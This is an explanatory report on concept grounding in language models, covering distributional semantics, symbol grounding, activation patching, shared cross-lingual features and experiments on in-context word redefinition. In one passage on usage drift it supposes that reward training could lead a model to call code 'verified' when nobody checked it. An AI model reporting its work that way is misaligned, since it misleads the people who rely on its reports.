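# Do language models' concepts need grounding outside language to stay reliable?

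## What are words, concepts and grounding in a language model?

A large language model is a neural network that learns from a very large body of text to predict how a passage continues. Chatbots such as ChatGPT run on these models. Some models also learn from images or sound. A text-only model can answer questions about dogs at length, but it has had no contact with dogs and has learned only from how people use the word "dog".

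Grounding usually means a connection between a representation inside a language model and something outside language. People disagree about whether a text-only model has any such connection, and about whether lacking one would make its concepts less reliable.

### From text to numbers

A language model is a system that gives a probability to every word that could follow a stretch of text. In an example from the standard textbook *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026), the text is "So long and thanks for", and the model gives "all" a probability of 0.44, "the" 0.33 and "your" 0.15. To generate text, a program picks a word according to these probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the model again on the longer text.

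Language models process text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Most common English words are single tokens. The 12-word German title of one of Einstein's papers becomes 27 tokens, including three for "Energieinhalt" (energy content).

A network computes with numbers, so each token in its vocabulary has its own list of numbers, or vector. The field calls this list the token's embedding. An older and cruder kind of embedding, which simply counts neighbours, shows most easily what such a list can record. In an earlier draft of the textbook, Jurafsky and Martin (2025), in *Speech and Language Processing*, give counts from Wikipedia of how often some words turn up close to others:

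| | computer | data | result | pie | sugar |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| cherry | 2 | 8 | 9 | 442 | 25 |
| strawberry | 0 | 0 | 1 | 60 | 19 |
| digital | 1,670 | 1,683 | 85 | 5 | 4 |
| information | 3,325 | 3,982 | 378 | 5 | 13 |

Each row is a vector. The usual measure of similarity between two vectors *a* and *b* is the cosine, (*a* · *b*) / (|*a*| |*b*|), which is the sum of the products of their matching entries divided by the product of their lengths. For counts like these, it ranges from 0, where two words share no neighbours, to 1, where they have the same neighbours in the same proportions. On these five columns, the cosine of "cherry" and "strawberry" is 0.97, although one word is much more frequent than the other, and the cosine of "cherry" and "digital" is 0.02.

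A language model's embeddings are shorter and denser than this list of counts, and the model learns their values during training. A single value rarely represents anything a person could name, but words used in similar ways still tend to have similar vectors.

A token's embedding is the same wherever the token appears. "Mouse" starts from the same vector after "the cat chased the" as after "click the left button of the". The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science's *Distributional Semantics* describes these token embeddings as, in effect, the model's lexicon. The network passes them through a stack of layers. Each layer takes the vector at every position in the text, mixes in information from earlier positions (a mechanism called attention) and passes a changed vector to the next layer. These intermediate vectors are the model's hidden states. By the upper layers, the vector at "mouse" can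 differ a great deal between the two sentences. The model computes its probabilities for the next token from the final vector at the last position in the text.

A representation is the list of numbers that stands for a piece of text at some point in the network. "Concept" is a looser term for an internal state, or a pattern of states, that the model uses to treat a class of things alike, whatever word names them. If "car", "automobile" and the German "Auto" all produce the same pattern, and the model's answers depend on that pattern, then the model has a concept of cars that is not specific to any one word.

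### Where the numbers come from

The adjustable numbers in a network are its parameters. Meta trained its Llama 3.1 405B model, which has 405 billion parameters, on more than 15 trillion tokens. The first and longest stage of training is pretraining, in which the network predicts the next token of a real text. An algorithm compares the prediction with the actual token and adjusts the parameters to make that token a little more probable. The process then repeats for the next token.

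A model can learn a surprising amount from predicting words. Jurafsky and Martin point out that it can learn that peonies are flowers from a sentence that lists roses, dahlias and peonies and ends in "flowers", and that it can learn some arithmetic from "the square root of 4 is 2". It can also learn that professors are men from repeated sentences in which a professor is always "he". A training procedure based only on prediction cannot distinguish patterns that reflect facts about flowers from patterns that reflect writers' habits.

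Pretraining yields a model that continues text. Developers then train it further so that it answers questions and follows requests. In instruction tuning, they show it hundreds of thousands of questions and instructions with suitable replies. Other methods use rewards. The model produces answers, people or automatic checks score them, and the algorithm makes high-scoring answers more probable. Both kinds of training change the parameters. When someone uses the finished model, the parameters usually stay fixed, and the user's text affects only the hidden states.

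### What a word's neighbours can teach

The idea that use reveals meaning predates language models. In *Distributional Structure*, Harris (1954) held that the difference in meaning between two words corresponds roughly to the difference in their surroundings. Linguists call the idea that words in similar contexts tend to have similar meanings the distributional hypothesis. Textbooks usually pair Harris with J. R. Firth, who wrote that you shall know a word by the company it keeps. Brunila and LaViolette, in *What company do words keep*, reread both men's writings and found two quite different theories, one limited to linguistic forms and the other including the wider setting in which people speak. Text-only models learn from something close to linguistic forms alone.

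A made-up word shows how the process works:

- He sharpened the tolver before he cut the hedge.
- Don't leave the tolver out, the blade will rust.
- She hung the tolver back on its hook in the shed.
- The tolver won't get through a thick branch, so fetch the saw.

The first sentence tells readers that a tolver has an edge and something to do with hedges. The next tells them it is at least partly metal. The hook suggests that one person can lift it, and the saw shows that its strength is limited. By the end, most readers will think a tolver is something like garden shears. Jurafsky and Martin do the same with a real word, "ongchoi", which appears with garlic, rice and salty sauces, much as spinach and chard do. Ongchoi is water spinach, a leafy green.

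If a model has never seen the word "tolver", its tokenizer will probably split it into familiar pieces, such as "tol" and "ver". If several sentences in a prompt use "tolver" alongside "sharpened", "hedge" and "blade", attention can draw on those words, making the hidden states at later uses of "tolver" resemble those at "shears". This effect lasts only as long as the prompt. If pretraining had included thousands of such sentences, they would have changed the model's parameters, and the model would represent the word's meaning even in passages that don't explain it.

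The distributional hypothesis supports only a loose similarity in meaning between words that appear in similar contexts. "Hot" and "cold", for example, appear in much the same contexts despite being opposites. The hypothesis also places words only relative to one another, so "tolver" ends up near "shears" and "shears" near "clippers". A reader who has held a pair of shears learns more from this than where "tolver" sits among other words, because she already knows what shears are.

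### The dictionary with no way out

In *The Symbol Grounding Problem*, Harnad (1990), a psychologist then at Princeton, imagined a learner without that advantage. He was writing about the symbolic AI of his day, programs that combine tokens by explicit rules based only on the tokens' shape. People can read the tokens as meaning something. He asked how that meaning could belong to the system itself, when it seemed to depend on the people reading the tokens.

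Harnad imagined trying to learn Chinese using only a Chinese-to-Chinese dictionary, where looking up a string of characters leads only to more strings and never to what they mean. He thought this would be difficult but perhaps possible for someone learning Chinese as a second language, since people who decipher ancient scripts do something similar by drawing on their first language and their knowledge of the world. He thought it would be impossible for someone learning Chinese as a first language, and added in a note that access to the whole of Chinese literature would not change this. A text-only language model seems to be in a similar position.

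His remedy was to tie a basic stock of words to the senses. A system would learn to recognise horses by the features that reliably distinguish images of horses from images of everything else, and would learn to recognise stripes in the same way. It could then learn "zebra" from the description "horse with stripes" alone, and recognise a zebra the first time it saw one. Only the basic words therefore need to be tied directly to the senses, and all the others can be grounded through definitions.

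A language model is not a symbol system in this sense, because the statistics of the language have shaped its vectors, so they are not arbitrary in the way that characters are. Harnad listed freedom from the grounding problem among the strengths of neural networks, but he had in mind networks that learned from sensory input. Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023) point out in *The Vector Grounding Problem* that a network trained only on text seems to be in the same position as Harnad's learner with the dictionary, relating numbers only to other numbers as the learner related characters only to other characters.

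### Five kinds of grounding

Part of the trouble with this debate is that "grounding" has several meanings. Coelho Mollo and Millière, who are philosophers, separate five.

Referential grounding is whatever makes a representation stand for a thing, kind or property in the world, called its referent. The word "Paris" and a map of Paris both stand for the city. Sensorimotor grounding links a representation to the system's own perception or action. For example, a person's concept of football is linked to the movement of kicking and the sound of the ball.

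Relational grounding links words to other words, as when someone learns that bachelors are unmarried men. This is grounding only in a loose sense, because the links stay within language, and distributional learning provides many of them. Communicative grounding is what speakers do to make sure they understand each other. For example, one says "the dog", the other asks "the big one?", and they go on once they agree. Epistemic grounding ties language to a store of recorded information. MYCIN, a medical program of the 1970s, searched a base of facts and rules to suggest a diagnosis for blood infections. Companies that advertise a chatbot as "grounded" in search results usually mean epistemic grounding.

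Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that only referential grounding answers Harnad's question, which rules out Harnad's own answer, sensorimotor grounding. They argue that linking the word "football" to a stored image of a pitch connects one internal representation to another, and doesn't explain what makes the image about a pitch. Harnad saw no gap there because he thought the link between a horse and the sensory image of it was simply cause and effect. Cojocariu (2026), in *How Do We Ground ‘Grounding’*, thinks the problem is still unsolved but agrees that referential grounding is the kind that counts.

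The peer-reviewed version of *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2026) argues that text-trained models can meet the conditions for reference, contrary to Harnad's view that no amount of text would be enough. In a blog post about their paper, Coelho Mollo and Millière stress that a system can have internal states about the world without having a mind, understanding language or being conscious.

### Reliable concepts and drifting words

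In this report, a concept is reliable if it is consistent across wordings, fits the things it is about, and can be corrected when usage changes. "Reliable concept" is not an established term, so this working definition is the report's own.

We can test a model's consistency by asking the same question in different words or in another language and checking whether the answer stays the same. Its concept of a whale fits if the things it treats as whales are in fact whales. A model that classed whales as fish in every wording and language would be consistent but still fail on fit.

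Correctability is harder to judge, because a correction should change every answer it bears on and no others. In 2006 the International Astronomical Union redefined "planet", and Pluto no longer qualified. A model that has learned the new usage should count eight planets instead of nine and name Neptune as the outermost, but it should not change its answer about how long Pluto takes to orbit the Sun. Correctability can also work against consistency, because a model that revises its concept of a whale whenever a user insists that whales are fish is easy to correct but will not keep the same concept for long.

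Usage drift is a change in how a word is used. It can occur across a community, as it did with the astronomers, or within a single prompt. When a community changes its usage, the parameters of existing models don't change, so the models' usage becomes outdated. Within a prompt, a contract may define "day" as a working day, and a model reading it has to count accordingly. The parameters don't change in this case either, so the hidden states have to represent the new meaning.

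Further training can also change how a model uses a word while everyone else uses it as before. Suppose raters give higher marks to reports that describe code as "verified". The model may learn to write "verified" more often, including about code that nobody has checked. We could not tell from the reports alone whether the model still distinguishes checked from unchecked code internally and has changed only its use of the word, or whether the distinction itself has blurred.

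### Two questions to keep apart

Even if a model's words are about something, its concepts may not stay dependable, as judged by consistency, fit and correctability. For example, a stuck fuel gauge gives undependable readings, but they are still about the fuel in the tank, which is why the driver can call them wrong.

Good performance does not settle whether a language model's words have meaning. Harnad said that symbol grounding is strictly a problem for people who want to model minds. If an automated dictionary does its job, he argued, there is no reason to demand that its symbols have meaning of their own. He added that grounding might still improve performance, especially in robotics and machine vision. This is a claim about dependability, and experiments can test it without first settling what makes a word refer to something.

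## Does a model hold a concept apart from the word for it?

If a model kept one internal state for "dog" and an unrelated one for the French "chien", it would have to learn every fact about dogs twice. A correction made in English would also not change its answers in French. A concept's reliability therefore depends partly on whether the model stores it separately from the words for it.

To show that a model holds a concept apart from the word for it, researchers have to find one internal state that the model uses across several words or languages, and then show that changing this state changes the model's output. Finding similar states is not enough, because two states can be similar in ways that don't affect the output.

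### Copying a state from one run into another

Researchers use activation patching to test what a hidden state does. They run the model on a source text and save the hidden state at a chosen layer and position. They then run the model on a target text and replace the state there with the saved one, so the later layers compute from the saved state. If the answer moves towards the one that fits the source text, the saved state held information that the later layers use.

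*A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations* (2026) gives a simple example. The source text is "the linguist will see the student. the student will be seen by the", and the target text has "actor" in place of "linguist". Without intervention, the model should complete the target with "actor". If copying a single state from the source makes it answer "linguist" instead, that state carried the person's identity. In early layers the copy works at the word for the person, and in late layers it works at the last word of the prompt, so the information moves from one position to the other as the layers process the text.

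### Book and lemon

Dumas, Wendler and colleagues (2024), in *Separating Tongue from Thought*, applied the method to translation, mainly in Llama 2 7B, a model with 32 layers. Each of their prompts lists five words with their translations and ends with a sixth word still to translate. In their main example, the source prompt asks for the Italian for a German word meaning "book", and the target prompt asks for the Chinese for a French word meaning "lemon". They copied the state at the very end of the source prompt, where the model is about to answer, into the same place in the target prompt. They did this one layer at a time, for 200 pairs of prompts. Four answers were possible:

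| Answer | What the copied state supplied | Layers where this happened |
|---|---|---|
| "lemon" in Chinese | neither language nor concept | 0 to 11 |
| "lemon" in Italian | the output language only | 12 to about 16 |
| "book" in Italian | both language and concept | about 16 to 31 |
| "book" in Chinese | the concept only | none |

A copy made in the early layers has no effect because the end of the prompt does not yet hold anything specific to the translation. The later layers take that information from the rest of the target prompt. From layer 12, copying transfers the output language, and a few layers later it also transfers the concept. This order may be specific to translation, since Dumas and colleagues mention parallel work on recalling facts that found the opposite order.

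Two explanations fit the table. The model might work out the concept of a book, whatever the input language, and then express it in Italian. Or it might hold only "the German word for book" and use a separate routine for each pair of languages.

To move the concept without the language, the team instead copied from the last token of the word to be translated, and overwrote that position at a chosen layer and every later layer. The model then gave the Chinese for "book" with high probability, as long as the copying began by about layer 15. However, a model with a German-to-Chinese routine would have done the same.

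Averaging separates the two explanations. Suppose that the state for a concept *c* in language *l* is a sum, *z*(*c*) + *z*(*l*), of a part for the concept and a part for the language. The average over *k* languages is then

*z*(*c*) + (1/*k*) [*z*(*l*₁) + … + *z*(*l*ₖ)],

which leaves the concept intact and blurs the languages together. If the states don't split up in this way, the average should be a muddle of German, Dutch and Russian words that no single translation routine can handle.

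Dumas and colleagues averaged the states for "book" from source prompts whose input languages were German, Dutch, Chinese, Spanish and Russian. When they put the average into the French-to-Chinese prompt, the probability of the right Chinese word rose. Averaging over several prompts in one language pair produced no such rise. The averaged states also did better in five other models, including Mistral 7B, Llama 3 8B and Llama 2 70B. Llama 2 7B could also write a definition from an averaged state. By an automatic measure of similarity, these definitions were about as close to the dictionary's as the ones it wrote when given the word.

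This is good evidence against a separate routine for every language pair, though the design has gaps. One of the input languages was Chinese, the language of the answer, so the average included a state from the Chinese word itself. The team also counted an answer as right if its first token was right. The words were simple, and Dumas and colleagues wonder how a model would represent "Waldeinsamkeit", a German word for the feeling of being alone in the woods, which has no ready equivalent in other languages.

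### Stricter tests on newer models

Körner, Müller-Eberstein and colleagues (2026), in *When Meanings Meet*, closed some of these gaps. In their main setting, they left English and both languages of the target prompt out of the average, and they scored whole words because "organ" and "organizer" may begin with the same token. They tested EuroLLM-1.7B, a small European model, on 398 different nouns at 26 saved stages of its training. For most language pairs, the averaged state produced the right word at least as often as plain translation did, starting early in training.

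Part of the improvement from averaging may come from choosing between the senses of an ambiguous word. Dumas and colleagues also read through the answers by hand and found an example in the French "avocat", which means both "lawyer" and "avocado". The model translated it as "avocado" without patching and as "attorney", the answer the test expected, with the averaged state. Few languages use one word for both, so an average over many languages favours the sense their words share. This also means that the state from a single language carried some of its word's ambiguity.

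Patching needs controls because a state copied from a successful run might help for reasons unrelated to the concept, such as by switching the model to a language it handles better. In *Language Defaults Before Content*, Qian and Scherrer (2026) took items that a model gets right in one language and wrong in another, and copied states from the successful run into the failing one. As controls, they also copied in states from a successful run on a different item, and an average over all successful runs.

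In Gemma 3 4B, all of these copies switched the output to English at layers 15 and 16, so the switch did not depend on the content of any sentence. At layer 17, the matching state began to outperform the others. On a four-option reading test, it raised accuracy from 22% to 71%, while the mismatched and average states stayed near the 25% expected from guessing. Qwen3.5-9B and Llama 3.1 8B showed the same order at different depths.

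The jump on the reading test is weaker evidence than the translation results, because the model answers the test with a letter. The right letter is the same in every language, so the copied state may have held little more than "C". In translation, the matching state at layer 17 improved the output slightly, by 1.8 points on a 0-to-100 measure of overlap with a reference translation, and a state from the wrong sentence made it worse by 2.4 points.

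All of these models had read several languages, so shared concepts might be a product of training on them together. Zhou, Salhan and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Lingual Alignment Without Joint Training*, removed that possibility by using models that had each learned from one language only, with separate vocabularies and texts. They looked for a single rotation *W* that brings one model's sentence vectors *X* as close as possible to another's vectors *Y* for the same sentences in translation:

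minimise ‖*XW* − *Y*‖², subject to *W*ᵀ*W* = *I*.

A rotation (or a reflection, which the condition also allows) keeps every distance and angle, so it cannot make two sets of points match if they are arranged differently. After rotation, the nearest vector belonged to the correct translation for an average of 89% of test sentences across 36 language pairs, compared with 0.2% without rotation.

Zhou and colleagues then took the English model's state at a country name, such as "France" in "The capital of France is", rotated it, and patched it into the German model in place of another country in a German prompt. This made the capital of the English prompt's country more probable in 85% of cases. The German model's own states did so in 98% of cases, and random states in about half. Across five target languages, including Japanese and Chinese, rotated states did so in 66% to 85% of cases.

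The measure is lenient, since a capital can become more probable without becoming the model's answer. Computing the rotation also required sentences that people had already translated. Even so, this is the strongest evidence here that models can learn similar concepts from different words, because the two models shared no word forms, parameters or training texts. Other researchers have similarly compared models trained on text with models trained on images.

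### Features that several languages share

Patching copies a whole state at once. To pick out a single concept within it, researchers often use a sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns to rebuild each hidden state *h* from a few entries in a large dictionary of directions:

*h* ≈ *b* + *a*₁*d*₁ + *a*₂*d*₂ + …

Each direction *d* is a feature, its weight *a* is how strongly the feature is active, *b* is a constant, and most weights are zero. A feature that becomes active for "small", "petit" and the Chinese word for "small" might represent a concept that doesn't belong to any one language.

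Brinkmann, Wendler and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Share Representations of Latent Grammatical Concepts*, found features of this kind for grammatical number, gender and tense in Llama 3 8B and Aya 23 8B. When they removed only the features that several languages shared, classifiers for these properties fell to near-chance accuracy in every language. They could also change the grammar of a translation by adjusting the features. Anthropic reports features in its Claude models that English, French and Chinese share. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), its researchers also intervened on the model's multilingual processing. According to a reader's review by ht0324, swapping the task (antonym or synonym), the word it applied to ("small" or "hot") or the language worked well. *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders* (2025) varied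 the share of English in the training text and found that shared processing emerged even when no language dominated.

A concept can also be active when its word appears nowhere. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Anthropic's researchers described to Claude 3.5 Haiku a woman who was 30 weeks pregnant and had high blood pressure, a headache and pain under her right ribs, then asked what other symptom a doctor should ask about. The model suggested visual disturbances, a sign of preeclampsia. The prompt never named the condition, but features that respond to the word "preeclampsia" were active. When the researchers suppressed those features, the model instead suggested asking about decreased appetite, which fits a bile duct disorder. The researchers describe this as a single brief case study.

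Al Ghussin, Gurgurov and colleagues (2026), in *Multilingual Steering by Design*, warn that a sparse autoencoder trained only on English represents the links between languages weakly and can miss rarer features of other languages entirely. Whether a feature appears to be shared between languages or specific to one therefore depends partly on the text used to train the autoencoder.

### One vector, or a pattern of relations?

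The sum *z*(*c*) + *z*(*l*) treats a concept as a fixed vector to which its surroundings add something. Much work on steering models relies on a similar assumption. To make a model more polite, for instance, an engineer finds a direction for politeness and adds it to the hidden states.

In *Language Models Represent and Transform Concepts with Shared Geometry*, Hu, Niu and Varma (2026) tested this picture with about 1,000 English words. They put each word *w* in a neutral prompt, "Thinking of the following concept: *w*", and in five others that asked about its category, its sensory properties, a typical situation, the feelings it evokes or general knowledge about it. For each of the five, they computed the word's displacement, which is its vector in that prompt minus its vector in the neutral one. If a prompt only added something to a fixed concept, all the words would move by the same amount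 in the same direction.

Each word moved in its own direction, and the single most important direction accounted for only 7% to 15% of the variation. Abstract words varied more in direction than concrete ones, and words with many close neighbours in meaning moved less. Both correlations were modest, with absolute values of around 0.2 to 0.4.

The fixed vector is still a fair approximation. The spread that Hu and colleagues report implies a typical angle of 38 to 50 degrees between a word's displacement and the average one, whereas unrelated displacements would be about 90 degrees from the average. So a prompt moves all the words in roughly the same direction, and steering with a single vector captures that shared movement but misses the large part that differs from word to word.

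The relations among the words were much more similar across models than comparing individual vectors would suggest. In a study of 23 models from six families, the similarity of these relations stayed above 0.7 (1 is a perfect match) through most of the layers for most pairs of models. The displacements also had a common structure. To predict how a word would move in Llama 3.1 8B, the team took the known movements of other words in that model and weighted them by how similarly those words moved in Qwen2.5-7B. The predictions were clearly better than ones made with shuffled weights.

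On this view, the constant part of the concept of a dog is mostly its position relative to other concepts, close to wolves and pets and far from taxes, while its exact position depends on the sentence. A prompt can change even these relative positions. Hu and colleagues worked only in English, so they did not test whether changing the language also moves each concept differently. If it does, averaging over languages recovers the part of a concept that the languages share and loses the rest, as it did with "avocat".

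### Readable is not the same as used

The main objection to much of this work is that researchers can find patterns in a model that the model does not use. A hidden state has thousands of numbers, and some may track a concept as a by-product of something else. *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions* (2026) makes this point about features, arguing that only an intervention can show that a feature contributes to the output, because the feature's activity alone does not.

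Qian and Scherrer found the gap in both directions. In Gemma, 50 features captured more than 90% of the direction that separates Swedish from Norwegian Nynorsk, so the difference between the two languages was easy to read. But copying the whole state at that point switched only 6% to 7% of the answers in closely related pairs like this one, compared with 0% to 3% without copying. Switching to English showed the reverse. Copying the state put 76% to 97% of answers into English, and adding one fixed vector worked about as well, but none of the language features they selected and checked by hand had any effect. They caution that the missing information may act from other positions in the text, and that a different dictionary might contain the right features.

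The objection therefore applies to only some of the experiments. Hu and colleagues measured similarities and made predictions but changed nothing inside a model, so their results don't show whether models use the relations they share. The close fit between rotated sentence vectors doesn't show this on its own either. The objection doesn't apply to the patching experiments or to those that removed, suppressed or swapped features, because in each of them changing the model's internal state changed its output.

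These experiments answer the question for the conditions tested. A successful patch shows that a model's later layers can use a state averaged over five languages. But no ordinary text produces such a state, so there is some doubt about how often the layers rely on one like it. Anthropic's researchers note a similar problem, since several of their interventions had to be much stronger than the features' normal activity.

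### Where the word still shows through

The separation between concept and word is clearest for common nouns in languages with plenty of training text. For other words and languages, the form of the word has more influence. Körner and colleagues found that EuroLLM learned to copy words before it learned to translate them, and it went on copying French words that look English, such as "coin" (corner) and "tour" (tower). Patching in the averaged state corrected "tour", but on the rarest words it did worse than plain translation from French and Spanish, which suggests that the model had no well-developed common state for those words.

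Tokenizers also usually split rare words, so the network has to assemble their meaning from pieces that occur in unrelated words too. In *Tokens, the oft-overlooked appetizer*, Zimmerman, Hudon and colleagues (2024) argue that tokens determine which patterns of use a model can learn, and that token boundaries that cut across the meaningful parts of words hide some of those patterns. They present many of their wider claims as conjectures. Neither study shows how much of the trouble with rare words comes from splitting and how much from their rarity.

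Splitting words into tokens also affects the measurements. Dumas and colleagues copied the state at a word's last token, assuming the model has put the whole word together by then, whereas Hu and colleagues averaged the states over all its tokens. The "concept" measured for a long or unusual word can differ between studies for this reason alone.

A model's representation of a concept seems to depend less on the particular word when there is more surrounding text. In Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2025), researchers compared English paragraphs with their French translations and found that the last sentences shared more active features than the first. Unrelated paragraphs showed the opposite trend. The researchers call the result preliminary, but it fits the idea that a model builds a fuller representation, less tied to one language, as it reads. Agreement also varies with the languages compared.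 Zhou and colleagues found closer agreement between English and German models (0.82) than between Chinese and Arabic ones (0.64).

Using the same internal state for English and French helps a model answer consistently in both languages, but it doesn't make the answers accurate. Dumas and colleagues suggest that Western cultural biases may spread through the shared concepts, and a mistake about whales could spread from one language to the others in the same way. Their experiments also don't show what makes the state for "book" refer to books, because every test compares words with other words.

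## What happens when a prompt gives a familiar word a new meaning?

Wang (2026), in *Persistent Priors, Preserved Targets*, gave language models a glossary that defines "doctor" as "forest", then had them name a word related to "doctor" using only that glossary. The new meaning calls for "forest", and the usual one suggests "hospital". Wang scored the result as

log *P*("forest") − log *P*("hospital"),

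where *P* is the probability the model gives each word as its answer. A positive score means the new meaning wins. Each extra point makes "forest" about 2.7 times more probable relative to "hospital".

Gemma-2-2B-Instruct, a small Google model, scored about 8.03, so "forest" was roughly 3,000 times as probable as "hospital". Wang then replaced "doctor" in both places with words with only weak associations, such as "class", and changed nothing else. The average score over six such words was 16.64, making "forest" about 17 million times as probable. The usual meaning of "doctor" therefore lowered the score by about 8.6 points. The model's answer alone would not have revealed this, because it was "forest" either way.

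The design borrows from the Stroop task, in which people say the colour of a word's ink and are slower when the word names a different colour. People's colour concepts have sensorimotor grounding, so this kind of interference is not by itself a sign that a concept lacks grounding.

### How much the usual meaning interferes

Wang tested 176 redefinitions, each worded in four ways, on 11 models with 1 to 9 billion parameters. Compared with neutral words, familiar words weakened the new meaning by an average that ranged from 1.31 points in the instruction-tuned Gemma-2-9B to 2.71 in Qwen2.5-7B, which cuts the new meaning's advantage by a factor of about 4 to 15. "Doctor" is an extreme case, and in about a fifth of the cases the familiar word did no worse than the neutral ones.

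Redefining a word hurt performance most when the new meaning was arbitrary, such as "apple" meaning "river" (3.97 points). It hurt less when the new meaning was one the word can already have, such as "jaguar" for a car (2.66) or "thread" for a computer process (2.54), and least when the new meaning was the word's opposite, such as "small" meaning "big" (1.16).

Wang measured the strength of the old association by asking the same questions with no redefinition in the prompt. The more a model preferred the usual associate without the redefinition, the more interference it showed with it. Each extra point of preference added 0.15 to 0.20 points of interference for every kind of redefinition except opposites, where Wang found no clear relation.

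Wang's statistical model links both larger size and instruction tuning to less interference. The averages for individual models suggest that size helped only the tuned ones:

| Model | Smaller version | Larger version |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, pretrained only | 2.31 (1.5B) | 2.71 (7B) |
| Qwen2.5, instruction-tuned | 2.58 (1.5B) | 1.72 (7B) |
| Gemma 2, pretrained only | 1.67 (2B) | 2.33 (9B) |
| Gemma 2, instruction-tuned | 2.56 (2B) | 1.31 (9B) |

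The test is also an easy test of the new meaning, because the right answer appears in the definition. A model can do well by copying "forest" without working out anything about forests. Asking for something found in a "doctor" and looking for "trees" would be a harder test.

### Restoring the lost advantage

Wang next used activation patching to find out which hidden states could undo the interference. This part covered only opposites, in five models of 1 to 2 billion parameters. A typical prompt declares that in this game "small" means "big", then asks for a synonym of "small". Wang ran a neutral version of the prompt, with a word such as "item" in place of "small", and copied states from it into the original. With *M* as the lead of "big" over "tiny", the recovery was

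*R* = (*M*patched − *M*conflict) / (*M*neutral − *M*conflict),

so 1 means that the copy restored the whole lead and 0 means that it restored nothing.

Copying the states at both occurrences of "small" recovered 59–89% of the lead, depending on the model. Also copying the state at "big" in the definition raised the range to 92–106%. The word "big" is the same in both prompts, but its hidden state differs because the words before it differ.

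As a control, Wang took the state at "big" from a different redefinition and left the other two copies in place. The lead shrank below its starting point, on average, in all five models. The model's score for "tiny" still fell by at least as much as it had with the matching state, but its score for "big" fell much further. Weakening the old meaning is therefore not enough to put the new one ahead. This control doesn't isolate what the state at "big" contributes, because the replacement usually came from a prompt with a different new meaning, such as "cold". The result may show only that the model needs some trace of the right word.

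### Two experiments on the days of the week

A word's meaning also includes its relations to other words. In language models, the vectors for the weekdays form a rough ring, with Monday between Sunday and Tuesday. Researchers can therefore observe what happens to this arrangement when a prompt introduces a new one.

Park, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *ICLR*, put the seven days of the week on a ring in random order and prompted Llama 3.1 8B with pairs of neighbours from that ring. They then computed the average vector for each day and found the principal components, the directions in which these vectors vary most. The first two components still showed the usual order of the week, and the new order appeared only in the third and fourth. Yet with enough pairs in the prompt, the model's answers followed the new order. When the team used unrelated words such as "apple", "bird" and "sand" instead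 of days, the new arrangement appeared in the first two components.

David and Fomin (2026), in *Context Is King*, reached a different result using representational similarity analysis, a method from neuroscience. It compares the distances between a model's vectors with the distances that a given arrangement predicts. They took one average vector per day, subtracted the mean of all seven, and measured the distance between each pair as 1 minus the cosine. On a ring of seven, the predicted distance between the days at positions *i* and *j* is

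*T*(*i*, *j*) = min(|*i* − *j*|, 7 − |*i* − *j*|).

In the usual week, Monday is 1 step from both Tuesday and Sunday. If a prompt instead gives the order Wednesday, Monday, Saturday, Thursday, Sunday, Tuesday, Friday, Monday is 3 steps from Tuesday. The score is the rank correlation, across all 21 pairs of days, between the measured distances between their vectors and the distances the order predicts. A score near +1 means that days close together on the ring also have similar vectors, and a score near 0 means no such relation. Researchers can score the same vectors against both orders to see which fits better.

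David and Fomin stated the new order outright, as a numbered list, and added that the normal order did not apply. They averaged the results over ten scrambled orders:

| Model | Days: usual order | Days: new order | Months: usual order | Months: new order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-4B | +0.24 | +0.31 | +0.38 | +0.46 |
| Qwen-9B | +0.44 | +0.10 | +0.19 | +0.60 |
| Qwen-27B | −0.01 | +0.67 | +0.12 | +0.71 |
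| Gemma-E2B | −0.06 | +0.60 | +0.23 | +0.59 |
| Gemma-E4B | +0.06 | +0.72 | +0.31 | +0.58 |
| Gemma-12B | −0.03 | +0.81 | +0.14 | +0.54 |
| Gemma-31B | −0.03 | +0.87 | +0.05 | +0.81 |

In the large models, the new order replaced the usual one almost entirely. Qwen-9B kept the usual order of the days, Qwen-4B fell in between, and Llama 3.1 8B hardly formed the new order (0.08). David and Fomin conclude that only capable models let the context override a strong old structure. Judging by their results, size seems to be only part of the explanation, since even the smallest Gemma model followed the new order of the days, and Qwen-9B adopted the new order for months but not for days.

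Seven days give only 21 distances, so a high score could happen by chance. To check, David and Fomin shuffled the day labels 2,000 times for each order in the two large models, and at most 0.8% of the shuffles scored as high as the real labels. The new order also beat the usual one when the prompt only mentioned a day or used it in a short story, though by less (about 0.5 in Gemma-31B, compared with 0.90 when the prompt asked about the order).

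### Why the two experiments disagree

The teams presented the new week differently. Llama had to infer the new order from pairs, and nothing in the prompt ruled out the usual week. David and Fomin's models were given the whole order in a list that explicitly replaced the usual order.

The teams also looked at different places in the prompt. Park and colleagues averaged the states at the day words, whereas David and Fomin used the state at the end of the prompt, before the model answers. In Gemma-31B, David and Fomin found that the state at the day word still followed the usual order, and that the new order replaced it towards the end of the sentence. If they had looked only at the day words, their result would have been closer to Park and colleagues', even in a large model with an explicit rule.

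The choice of model, Llama 3.1 8B, may be another reason, since it failed to build the new order even when David and Fomin stated it. The measures differ too. Principal components can show both arrangements in different directions, while a single correlation over all the distances mostly reflects whichever arrangement produces the larger differences.

Any of these differences could explain the disagreement, and neither team varied them one at a time. A direct test would give one large model the same reordered week, once as a rule and once as examples, and measure which order it represents both at the word and where it prepares its answer. For now, the two results are compatible, because the model can keep the usual order at the word while using the new one to prepare its answer.

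### New structure that the model does not use

A model may form a new arrangement but be unable to use it. *Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context* (Lepori, Linzen and colleagues, 2026) calls a representation inert in a given context if researchers can read it from the hidden states but it has no causal effect on the model's response.

Researchers placed 16 or 25 unrelated words on a grid or a line and showed models long walks, sequences in which each word neighbours the one before it. In Gemma 3 models with 4 to 27 billion parameters and in OLMo 2 13B, the words' vectors came to match the layout. When a model had to continue a walk immediately, it usually chose a valid neighbour. When the walk was in the user's message and the model had to answer after a few intervening tokens, it often failed, although the layout could be read from its hidden states just as well.

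In a second task, the walk was followed by examples of a rule, such as "move two places down the grid", which the model then had to apply to another word. The open models did poorly, reaching about 40% accuracy at best on the small grid. For one-step rules, that is little better than the 33% a model would score by guessing any neighbour it had seen in the walk. The words' vectors matched the layout less well in the examples of the rule than in the walk, so the model's representation of the new arrangement had already weakened by the time it had to apply the rule.

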